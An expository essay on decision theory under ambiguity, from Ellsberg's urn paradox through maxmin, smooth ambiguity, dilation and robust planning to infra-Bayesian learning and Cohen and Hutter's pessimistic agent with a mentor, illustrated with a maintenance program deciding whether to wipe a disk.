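Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that many reasonable people make and that no single set of probabilities can explain. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person considers four bets on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
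| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be their probabilities for red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II means that r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. No probabilities can satisfy both. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and III and IV are the same two bets with only that shared payoff changed.

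A version with two urns gives the same result. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and the same is true for black. If these preferences reflected probabilities, red and black would both be less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each urn.

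Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, though he cites an almost identical experiment by J. S. Chipman that supports them. A later survey, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), calls such behaviour ubiquitous in the real world. This doesn't show that people are right to choose this way. It is more interesting that many of the people Ellsberg tested stood by their choices after he had explained the conflict with the axioms, including Savage himself, the last time Ellsberg tested him.

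Neither maximin nor minimax regret explains the choices. All four bets have the same best and worst payoffs, and the regrets are the same for I and II as for III and IV. Ellsberg suggested that people combine their best estimate with the worst case they consider reasonable:

score = ρ × (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest reasonable expected value)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person trusts the estimate. If the $100 prize has a utility of 6 and ρ is 1/4, bet I has an expected value of 2 whatever the urn contains. The best estimate for bet II is also 2, but its expected value could be as low as 0, so it scores 0.5. Bet IV has an expected value of 4 whatever the urn contains. Bet III has a best estimate of 4 but a minimum of 2, so it scores 2.5. The formula therefore ranks bet I above bet II and bet IV above bet III, which matches both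 preferences.

For the disk, with a best estimate of 0.01 for B and a range from 0.001 to 0.05, proceeding scores 9.4ρ + 7.0(1 − ρ) and asking scores 8.9ρ + 8.5(1 − ρ), where ρ is the confidence in the best estimate. The two scores are equal when ρ is 0.75, so the program should proceed if ρ is higher and ask if it is lower.

Ellsberg noticed that the rule favours familiar actions because their risks seem well understood. He warned that people may feel this confidence only because they have overlooked a dangerous possibility. For example, an agent that has wiped a thousand disks without incident may see no ambiguity in wiping the next one.

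### How much caution, and about what?

Setting ρ to 0 in Ellsberg's formula gives maxmin expected utility, which picks the action with the highest minimum expected utility over a set of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices follow this rule for some set of priors exactly when the choices meet certain conditions, much as Savage had done for averaging. They weakened one of the standard conditions and added *uncertainty aversion*, under which a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of the two at least as much. For example, someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture works as a hedge.

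The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. Let q be the highest probability of B in the set. With L = 50, the worst expected value is 10 − 60q for proceeding and 9 − 10q for asking. The program should therefore proceed if q is below 0.02, ask if q is between 0.02 and 0.9, and hold if q is above 0.9. If the set contains every possible prior, the rule becomes maximin. An agent that holds because of maximin therefore acts as if it couldn't rule out a probability of more than 90 per cent that the disk contains the records.

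A wide set can mean that the agent knows little or that it dislikes ambiguity, and from its choices alone we can't tell which. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their agent first works out an action's expected value under each prior, then passes each result through an increasing function φ, and finally averages, using a weight μ for how plausible it considers each prior:

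V(action) = sum over priors π of μ(π) × φ(expected value of the action under π)

The weights describe the agent's beliefs, and the shape of φ describes its attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected value. If φ bends downwards, a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the agent prefers actions whose value depends less on which prior is right. Klibanoff and colleagues show that one family of curves, φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, describes an agent whose caution stays the same when every payoff rises by the same amount, with α setting the degree of caution.

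Suppose the program considers only two priors for B, 0.001 with a weight of 40/49 and 0.05 with a weight of 9/49, so that the average is again 0.01. Proceeding is worth 9.94 under the first prior and 7.0 under the second, while asking is worth 8.99 and 8.5. The table gives the certain payoff that the agent would value as much as each action.

| α | Proceed | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 9.40 | 8.90 | Proceed |
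| 0.5 | 8.98 | 8.89 | Proceed |
| 1 | 8.48 | 8.88 | Ask |
| 10 | 7.17 | 8.67 | Ask |
| Increasing without limit | 7.00 | 8.50 | Ask |

The choice changes when α is about 0.6. The last row matches maxmin expected utility, which Klibanoff and colleagues prove is the limit of their rule as ambiguity aversion grows. The smooth rule lets an agent be somewhat cautious without planning only for the worst prior. But it needs a weight for each prior, and the program has no more evidence for 9/49 than it had for 0.01. The rule suits problems where the weights have some basis, as when a manager has heard different probabilities from several experts and knows their track records.

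### Does cautious choice lead to foolish plans?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices will behave absurdly when a decision has more than one step. The following is one of their examples, adapted to Ellsberg's colours and a prize of 10.

A person can take a free bet that wins on red or yellow, or pay a tiny fee for a bet that wins on yellow and lets them choose between red and black once they learn the ball isn't yellow. They plan to pay the fee and choose black. This plan wins on black or yellow, which has a known probability of two thirds, so it is worth 6.67 minus the fee, while the free bet could be worth as little as 3.33.

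Now suppose the person learns that the ball isn't yellow. After they update every prior in the set, the probability of red could be anything from one third to 1. The lowest expected payoff is 3.33 for betting on red and 0 for betting on black, so the person abandons the plan and bets on red. They end up with a bet on red or yellow, which they could have had for free.

A person who foresaw this might refuse to hear whether the ball was yellow, which is strange because the information is free. They could instead make themselves keep to the original plan, but then money already spent would affect their choice. In another example, the person can pay to add a prize for yellow. If the price is 3, they pay it and later bet on black. If the price is 4, they decline and later bet on red. In both cases, when they choose the colour, they know only that the ball isn't yellow, and any money they paid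 is already gone.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a good habit. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet with hidden odds may well have rigged them, so it is sensible to refuse, but in the thought experiment nobody has a motive to rig the urn.

Gilboa and colleagues replied to the critique in the same 2009 volume of *Economics and Philosophy*. They accept that violating the sure-thing principle is a drawback, but think that acting on an invented probability is one too. In their view, rationality requires both consistency and justification, and sometimes no choice satisfies both. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable in the first place.

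The critique applies most to agents that act repeatedly on partial information, because the trouble comes from updating a set of priors. It matters little in the disk example, where a single answer settles the question. The reply is strongest when the prior has the least support, as it does when hypotheses fit the data equally well. For a single high-stakes choice with no basis for a probability, a moderate set of priors therefore seems easier to defend than one precise number.

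### What the worst-case rules leave out

Plain maximin is much harder to defend. It ignores likelihood, so evidence can change the choice only by ruling a hypothesis out completely. If the program learned that B was a million times less likely than it had thought, it would still hold. It would also give up an almost certain 9 from asking to avoid a very small chance of losing 1. Ellsberg, who was sympathetic to caution, thought that relying on maximin alone would mean ignoring even probability judgements supported by evidence.

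The rule also depends on there being a safe action. Suppose nobody is available to answer questions, and the program considers a third hypothesis, C, on which the disk is nearly full and leaving it alone will crash the hospital's patient monitors. If holding has a payoff of −51 under C, its worst case is slightly worse than the −50 for proceeding, so the rule recommends wiping the disk, even if B is quite likely and C has a probability of one in a billion. If both disasters were equally bad, the rule would give no guidance. An agent that runs a power station or looks after a patient often has no safe action, because doing nothing can be disastrous too.

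Minimax regret avoids some of this, but the action it recommends can depend on options that the agent rejects. Suppose someone offers to buy the disk, and the offer will expire before the program could get an answer to its question. Selling is worth 70 under A but −100 under B, where it would expose the patients' records. The best possible payoff under A rises from 10 to 70, which changes the regrets of the original three actions.

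| Regret, with L = 50 | Under A | Under B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Hold | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Ask | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Sell | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The program should now wipe the disk instead of asking. It rejects the offer because selling has the largest regret, but the offer has still changed its choice. Ellsberg noted the underlying problem in a footnote. A person who chooses by regret can't violate the sure-thing principle, because an event in which two actions have the same payoff gives both a regret of zero. But that person has no fixed ranking of the actions, because the ranking depends on which others are available. This is a serious weakness in an agent that generates its own options or can receive offers from other people.

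### A robot that treats its reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt to build one of these rules into a learning system, considers a robot whose designer may have left something out of its reward function. The designer, Alice, expects the robot to encounter dirt and grass. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but doesn't consider that there might be lava.

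A path's reward is a weighted sum of the features along it, so each lava cell adds the weight for lava. None of Alice's training maps contains lava, so this weight is always multiplied by zero. A weight of −50 would have produced the same behaviour in training as 0 or +50.

The robot therefore treats the reward function it received, w̃, as evidence about the one Alice intended, w. It assumes that

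P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

This means Alice is more likely to have written a reward function if it led to behaviour she would have liked *on the training maps*. β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over what she intended. Because the lava weight has no effect in training, its posterior is the same as its prior, so the robot remains uncertain about lava even though the reward function she wrote gives lava a definite value.

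Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over possible reward functions ignores the uncertainty, because maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the mean reward function. If the possible weights for lava are −50, 0 and +50, all equally likely, the mean is 0 and the robot walks straight through. The researchers instead drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If the sample includes −50, the robot goes around the lava.

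They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of each test map. In one version, the robot could identify lava directly, but its reward function gave lava an arbitrary weight. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in both simple versions, while a robot that took the reward literally was much more likely to enter it.

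In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the reward was a linear function of those numbers, the results were about as good as in the simple versions. When a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava cell as the target, and the robot can only be cautious about differences that appear in its inputs.

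In the disk example too, the worst-case rule, maximin, can recommend any of the three actions depending on the reference point for payoffs. A reward function specifies how much better one action is than another, but its zero point is usually arbitrary. Suppose that A and B are hypotheses about what the designer wants. If we measure every payoff against holding, as the original table does, maximin favours holding. If we measure against proceeding, by subtracting 10 from every payoff under A and adding 50 to every payoff under B, the worst cases become 0 for proceeding, −1 for asking and −10 for holding, so maximin favours proceeding. If we measure against the best action under each hypothesis, the shortfalls are the regrets, and maximin becomes minimax regret, which favours asking.

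Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Setting the value of the starting position to zero makes the robot tend to stay there when it is very uncertain. Comparing each path with the average features seen in training makes it fall back on familiar terrain, and this worked best. They think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that a familiar route usually existed, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Applying the worst case to each step separately worked much better than applying it to the whole path. The whole-path version needs a single sampled reward function that assigns low reward to every type of terrain, and a small sample may not contain one.

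The method doesn't distinguish new dangers from new opportunities, so the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. It also needs a version of realizability, because the intended reward function, or something close to it, must be among those it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develops the approach in that direction. It describes the cautious policy as one that seeks states whose reward varies little across the sampled reward functions, with worst-case planning as one way to find it. But low variance and a good worst case can conflict. If every sampled reward function assigns the gold a positive reward, some 5 and others 100, a worst-case planner that measures reward from zero will collect it, while a planner that only avoids variance will leave it.

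## Do worst-case rules still work for a learner that keeps learning?

A learner that acts repeatedly has to revise its set of priors between choices, usually by applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Suppose the maintenance program starts with a range of 0.001 to 0.05 for B, the hypothesis that the disk holds the hospital's only records. The program then finds a file that is three times as probable under A as under B. A prior of p for B becomes p/(p + 3(1 − p)), so the range moves to about 0.0003 to 0.017. Under maxmin expected utility with L = 50, the program should proceed whenever the top of the range is below 0.02, so this one file changes its choice from asking to wiping.

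Finding more files doesn't change the range if those files are equally probable under both hypotheses. Suppose L is 500 and nobody can answer questions. The worst expected value of proceeding is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5, so the program holds on the first day and every day after. An agent with a single prior of 0.01 would proceed, because its expected value of proceeding is 4.9.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which data can move probability between groups of observationally equivalent hypotheses but can't change how a prior divides it within a group. The smooth rule of Klibanoff and colleagues gives each prior its own weight, but if all the priors predict the same data, the data don't change those weights either. The rule would then also stay just as cautious as it was at the start.

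### A plan that the program will not keep

Permanent caution is at least consistent. A worse problem appears when the observations might be relevant but nobody knows how.

Suppose the probability of B, estimated from records of thousands of similar disks, is 0.015. Half of these disks have a lit lamp and half have a dark one, but nobody noted which disks held hospital records. With L = 50, proceeding is worth 10 − 60 × 0.015 = 9.1 and asking is worth 9 − 10 × 0.015 = 8.85. The program therefore plans to wipe the disk whether the lamp is lit or dark.

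Then the program looks at the lamp, which is lit. Let x be the probability of B for disks with a lit lamp. The average over both kinds of disk is 0.015, so the probability for dark ones is 0.03 − x, and x could be anything from 0 to 0.03. The worst expected value is now 8.2 for wiping and 8.7 for asking, so the program abandons its plan to wipe and asks. It would also have asked if the lamp had been dark, because the range would have been the same. But under every prior in its set, always asking is worth 8.85 and always wiping is worth 9.1. Updating and then applying the worst-case rule has therefore led the program to a policy that is worse under all of its own priors.

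Al-Najjar and Weinstein's bettor abandoned a plan in the same way, which decision theorists call *dynamic inconsistency*. The program's inconsistency comes from *dilation*, in which the range of probabilities for a hypothesis widens whatever the agent observes. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Our program would give up as much as 0.25 to avoid seeing the lamp.

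*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) stresses that dilation depends on the updating rule. One alternative to updating every prior is to keep only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. That doesn't help here, because every prior in the set gives a lit lamp a probability of one half. More data may not help either, because *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models dilation still occurs in the limit of large samples.

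Before looking at the lamp, the program needed only the average for all disks, which it had. Once it saw that the lamp was lit, it needed the figure for lit disks, which nobody had measured, which is why the range dilated. If the program knew that the lamp had nothing to do with the contents, x would be 0.015 and the range wouldn't widen. But a learner in an unfamiliar setting can seldom rule out such connections, so irrelevant signals could make it too cautious to be useful.

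### Two remedies and their costs

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, showed that an agent using maxmin expected utility at every stage is dynamically consistent, meaning it keeps to its plans, exactly when it updates each prior by Bayes' rule and its set of priors is *rectangular*. In a rectangular set, combining one prior's probabilities for the next observation with any priors' probabilities for what follows each possible observation always gives a prior that is also in the set.

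The program's set isn't rectangular, because a high probability of B for lit disks always comes with a low one for dark disks. Making it rectangular means adding priors in which both probabilities are 0.03. The overall probability of B could then be 0.03 as well, so the program would ask from the start and keep to that plan, but only by disregarding thousands of records that put the average at 0.015.

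The same thing happens in Epstein and Schneider's version of Ellsberg's urn. One bet has a known two-thirds chance of winning. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original priors, its chance could be as low as four ninths, and the agent no longer prefers it to the more ambiguous bet. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases, but they find it natural when the ambiguity concerns each next step separately. An example is a quantity that moves up or down by one, where the chance of rising lies somewhere in a fixed interval.

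Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the program expected to read the disk's serial number before it saw the lamp, it would need a different set. This is a problem when several agents learn things in different orders. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) constructs a game in which rectangular priors can't keep every player consistent.

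The other remedy is to choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it. This keeps the program's original priors and the 9.1 it gets from wiping. But once the lamp is lit, the program has to wipe the disk, although asking now has the better worst case. The policy requires this because of what would have happened if the lamp had been dark, even though the program has already seen that it is lit. The program also stays bound to its original priors, even if it later thinks of a danger it had missed.

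Planning also becomes harder. An agent with a single prior can find the best action for each possible history separately, but a committed maxmin agent may have to compare entire policies. With three actions and five yes-or-no observations, there are 32 possible histories and 3³² policies, or almost two quadrillion.

Lim favours commitment as the benchmark because it preserves the agent's original ambiguity. Choosing afresh after each observation is equivalent to planning with a larger set of beliefs. Lim proves that this adds no new priors over the hypotheses if and only if the original set doesn't link the agent's views about different groups of equivalent hypotheses. In the lamp example, the known average of 0.015 links the figure for lit disks to the figure for dark ones, so choosing afresh does add new priors. Commitment therefore looks like the better remedy there, provided that the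 records are trustworthy.

### Robust planning needs to know where the danger is

Engineers have a well-developed method for planning many steps ahead against the worst case. A *Markov decision process* is a model with a list of states, a list of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each of those probability distributions with a set. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, both from 2005, are the standard references. If the sets are rectangular, so that the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another, the value of a state s is

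V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) under P]

Here U(s, a) is the set of distributions for action a in state s, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. A planner can work backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning. Suppose a robot must take ten steps across a wet floor, with a chance of slipping of between 1 and 5 per cent at each step. Crossing is worth 10, a slip is worth 0 and there is no discounting. In the worst case the robot gets across with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which makes the attempt worth about 6. The robot should therefore prefer a dry detour that is certainly worth 7.

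The guarantee covers only what is in the sets, which somebody has to specify. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most research on learning in these models assumes that each set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains in the central model, usually a simulator. The designer therefore needs an accurate simulator and an idea of how far reality might depart from it.

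A learner that faces a novel danger has neither. For example, when distance is measured by relative entropy, as is common, any event that has zero probability in the simulator also has zero probability under every distribution in the ball, however large the ball. The rule would therefore not protect a robot from stairwells if its simulator contained none. Enlarging the sets to include every conceivable disaster would only turn the rule into plain maximin.

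### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing *Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of essays that takes a more ambitious approach. It presents a theory of learning for cases where none of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Such cases are normal for an agent in the physical world, because that world contains the agent itself and other things at least as complicated.

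An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy imagine a household robot that can predict how objects move with ordinary probabilities, but can describe how people behave only with a set of distributions. Its hypothesis can be true without containing an accurate model of a person, so assuming that the robot has a true hypothesis is a much weaker form of realizability.

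A hypothesis gives each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the learner might observe. The action's value is its lowest expected reward across that set. The learner can still average over hypotheses when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and use the worst case for the remaining uncertainty.

The update also differs from applying Bayes' rule to each prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain it using pairs (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed offset. A pair values a plan at

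λ × (expected reward under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some histories, the update removes them from μ but adds their expected reward to b. The agent therefore still counts the reward its plan would have received in the cases that didn't happen.

In the lamp example, the plan was to wipe the disk in either case. When the lamp turns out to be lit, the total under each prior is half the value of the action the program now takes, plus an offset of half the value of wiping a dark disk. Proceeding gives ½(10 − 60x) + ½(10 − 60(0.03 − x)), which equals 9.1 because the x terms cancel. Asking gives 8.6 + 25x.

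| What the program counts | Proceed | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lit lamp | 8.2 to 10 | 8.7 to 9 | Ask |
| The lit lamp and the offset | 9.1 | 8.6 to 9.35 | Proceed |

The full update then rescales the results without changing their ranking. The program keeps to its plan without consulting a table of policies or adding priors that contradict the records. It still needs information about what it would have done if the lamp had been dark. Like any committed agent, it acts partly for the sake of possibilities it has already ruled out.

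### What the regret bounds establish

A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose payoffs the learner has to discover. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version in which each arm has a set of distributions and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. Appel and Kosoy extended this to a wider class of problems, including robust Markov decision processes that the learner has to discover by acting in them. They define regret over T rounds as

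T × (best worst-case value under the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward)

Regret here compares the learner with what the true hypothesis guarantees, which may be much less than the best the learner could have achieved in hindsight. If the hypothesis guarantees 0.4 a round and the learner averages 0.39 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 10. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret on all of them will do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

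For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm keeps regret over T episodes to at most the order of H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so 100 times as many episodes make it ten times smaller. The best earlier bound on total regret grew as T^(2/3), so the same increase would make the average only about 4.6 times smaller.

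Part of the proof uses a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits on average whenever the market's forecasts violate the constraints of a true hypothesis. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep winning forever, and the forecasts must eventually satisfy the constraints of every true hypothesis. Another bettor, a pessimistic one, profits when the forecasts predict too much reward. This stops the learner from relying on good outcomes that a hypothesis permits but doesn't guarantee.

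The theorems assume that at least one hypothesis on the list is true, that the reward function is known, and that rewards are bounded. The result for Markov decision processes also assumes episodes that all start from the same state. These assumptions are reasonable for a theory of average performance, but they exclude irreparable losses. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes is a good result, but it allows complete failure in 100 of them. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

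### The arm that the agent leaves alone

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on bandit problems in May 2026. When they gave it a single prior and no ambiguity, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

They then gave the infra-Bayesian agent two arms that each paid either 1 or 0. The chance of a payment was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown process, possibly an adversary, chose new chances within those limits in every round. The agent always picks arm 2, even if arm 1 has been paying well for a long time, because arm 2 guarantees an average payment of at least 0.4.

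This is the right choice given what the agent has been told. An adversary that sets the chances could let arm 1 do well, then lower its chance once the agent switches to it. An agent that stays with arm 2 earns at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a round less than it would on the better arm, while one that stays with arm 1 can earn 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 less. But the conclusion depends on the hypotheses. If they also included "arm 1 always has at least a 0.7 chance of paying" and this was true, a learner that met Appel and Kosoy's standard would have to earn almost 0.7 a round, so it couldn't ignore arm 1.

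The experiment demonstrates the rule more than it shows that the rule beats averaging, because the Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2.

The other bandit experiment is more informative about danger. One arm had a 0.7 chance of paying 1 and the other had a 0.3 chance, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, but not "safe" ones, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more, but treated whether the world was safe or risky as ambiguous. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected value.

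| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. However, the prior had to be very wrong to produce this gap. The regret figures imply that each pull of the dangerous arm had a 1 per cent chance of the large loss, which is an expected loss of 10 per pull. Once a Bayesian agent knew which arm gave the higher reward, it would have avoided that arm if its prior probability of a risky world was above about 0.04.

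In the mostly safe setting, the cautious agent had a regret of 39.6. Taking the worse arm loses 0.4 a round on average, so this is equivalent to taking it 99 times. The agent avoided the better arm and never came to treat the world as safe. It had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate of 1.5 per cent corresponds to an average loss of about 15 per run. The caution wasn't worth it on average, though it could be if the loss from a catastrophe were many times larger or impossible to recover from.

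### The distance to large learned systems

These agents chose between two arms, considered a handful of hypotheses and had no states to plan through. Aryal and colleagues say that continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation, such as neural networks, remain open problems.

The obstacles are partly mathematical. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first efficient algorithm for a class of these problems, with regret that grows roughly as √T. It requires that the possible actions and outcomes each fill a ball, and that the rewards and constraints be linear. Small changes to these conditions make the problem *NP-hard*, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For example, if the outcomes fill a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, even finding the best action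 when the true hypothesis is already known is NP-hard. They also describe a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

Their algorithm is designed to earn a high total reward. If the environment never does some of the things that the true hypothesis allows, the learner never discovers that they are possible. Kosoy and Pathak point out that it doesn't need to, because possibilities that never occur don't affect its reward. But a learner may then discover a danger only by suffering the loss. Their bound also grows with the range of possible rewards, so for a catastrophe as large as the ones in the disk example, it could permit the loss that the worst-case rule was supposed to prevent.

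## Can a learner avoid harm by heeding its most cautious plausible hypothesis?

Suppose a committee of ten equally well-informed experts must decide whether an action is safe enough. Each expert has a theory that fits all the available data. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. Nine experts put the probability of harm at 0.001, and the tenth puts it at 0.5. The average is about 0.05, so if the tenth expert is right, the average understates the probability of harm by a factor of about ten. The highest estimate can't understate it, whichever expert is right.

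Bengio and colleagues introduce their bound on harm with a committee of this kind, and a learner can treat its hypotheses the same way. For each proposed action, it finds the *cautious hypothesis*, the plausible hypothesis that gives the highest probability of harm, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. Bengio had suggested this rule in his 2024 essay, arguing that if the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts harm, then at least one plausible hypothesis predicts harm.

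Unlike plain maximin, this rule stops a hypothesis from blocking actions once the data make it improbable enough. The difficulty is choosing that threshold, and two groups have worked out an answer in detail.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that acts indefinitely and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Robust planners start from a roughly accurate model, but this agent doesn't need one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a learner could get such a model only by visiting the failures the planner is supposed to avoid.

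At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability. Starting with the most probable, it adds them to a set until their combined share exceeds a number β. It then chooses a policy by this rule:

maximise, over policies π, the minimum over world-models ν in the set of V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if ν is true. In the disk example, hypothesis A (leftover files) has probability 0.99 and hypothesis B (the hospital's only records) has probability 0.01. If β is 0.95, A's probability alone exceeds it, so the agent leaves B out and wipes the disk. If β is 0.99, A's probability equals β but doesn't exceed it, so the agent includes B. The worst case for wiping is then −L, so holding is better.

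An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for it. The agent also keeps a posterior over the policies the mentor might be following. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its posteriors and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. It asks when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when its own worst-case value is zero.

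For example, suppose the disk is a single decision with L = 50, and rescale the payoffs to fit between 0 and 1. The catastrophe is worth almost 0, holding is worth 0.83 and a successful wipe is worth 1. Suppose also that β is 0.99 and the agent expects the mentor to wipe the disk. The agent draws A 99 per cent of the time, and the mentor's value is then 1, which is 0.17 better than holding. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is below 0.17 about 8 per cent of the time, so the agent asks with a probability of about 8 per cent and otherwise holds.

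Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking falls towards zero. Both results hold with probability 1, but only in the limit, so they don't bound how long the agent takes to reach this performance. The comparison with the mentor also starts from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that had already destroyed the records could meet this standard by coping with the aftermath as well as the mentor would, so a guarantee of safety requires a separate result.

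The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails earns only ½. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1. They also expect, based on an informal argument, that an advanced agent with β at 0.99 would outperform people at many tasks, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real.

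### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of a hospital's records. It says that the agent probably won't be the first to cause E:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the prior of a false world-model, called the doomsday twin, that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. For w to be above zero, the agent's list must include world-models complex enough to detect E.

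The proof depends on the twin and the true hypothesis being observationally equivalent until E happens. No data before then can lower the twin's odds relative to the truth, and the truth's posterior rarely falls far below its prior. The twin therefore stays in the set if β is close enough to 1, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose a different plan if one has a worst-case value above zero, and otherwise it will ask the mentor.

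The equivalence that makes the disk problem hard thus also provides protection. The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even be able to recognise it, but they need to trust the mentor, because the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing E.

β may have to be extremely close to 1. If the twin has a prior of 0.001, a β of 0.99999 limits the probability of failure to 0.00001/0.001, or 1 per cent. With a β of 0.99, the same calculation gives 10, which is no limit at all. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a while before the agent starts. The evidence from that period would eliminate many rival world-models and raise the truth and its twin together, so that β could be lower.

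The theorem also applies to good events. "Nobody has ever cured this disease" is a precedent with its own doomsday twin. A β high enough to prevent a catastrophe whose twin has a prior of 0.001 will also tend to stop the agent from being the first to do anything whose twin has a higher prior. The agent can improve on the mentor's choices, but it has to leave most unprecedented actions to the mentor.

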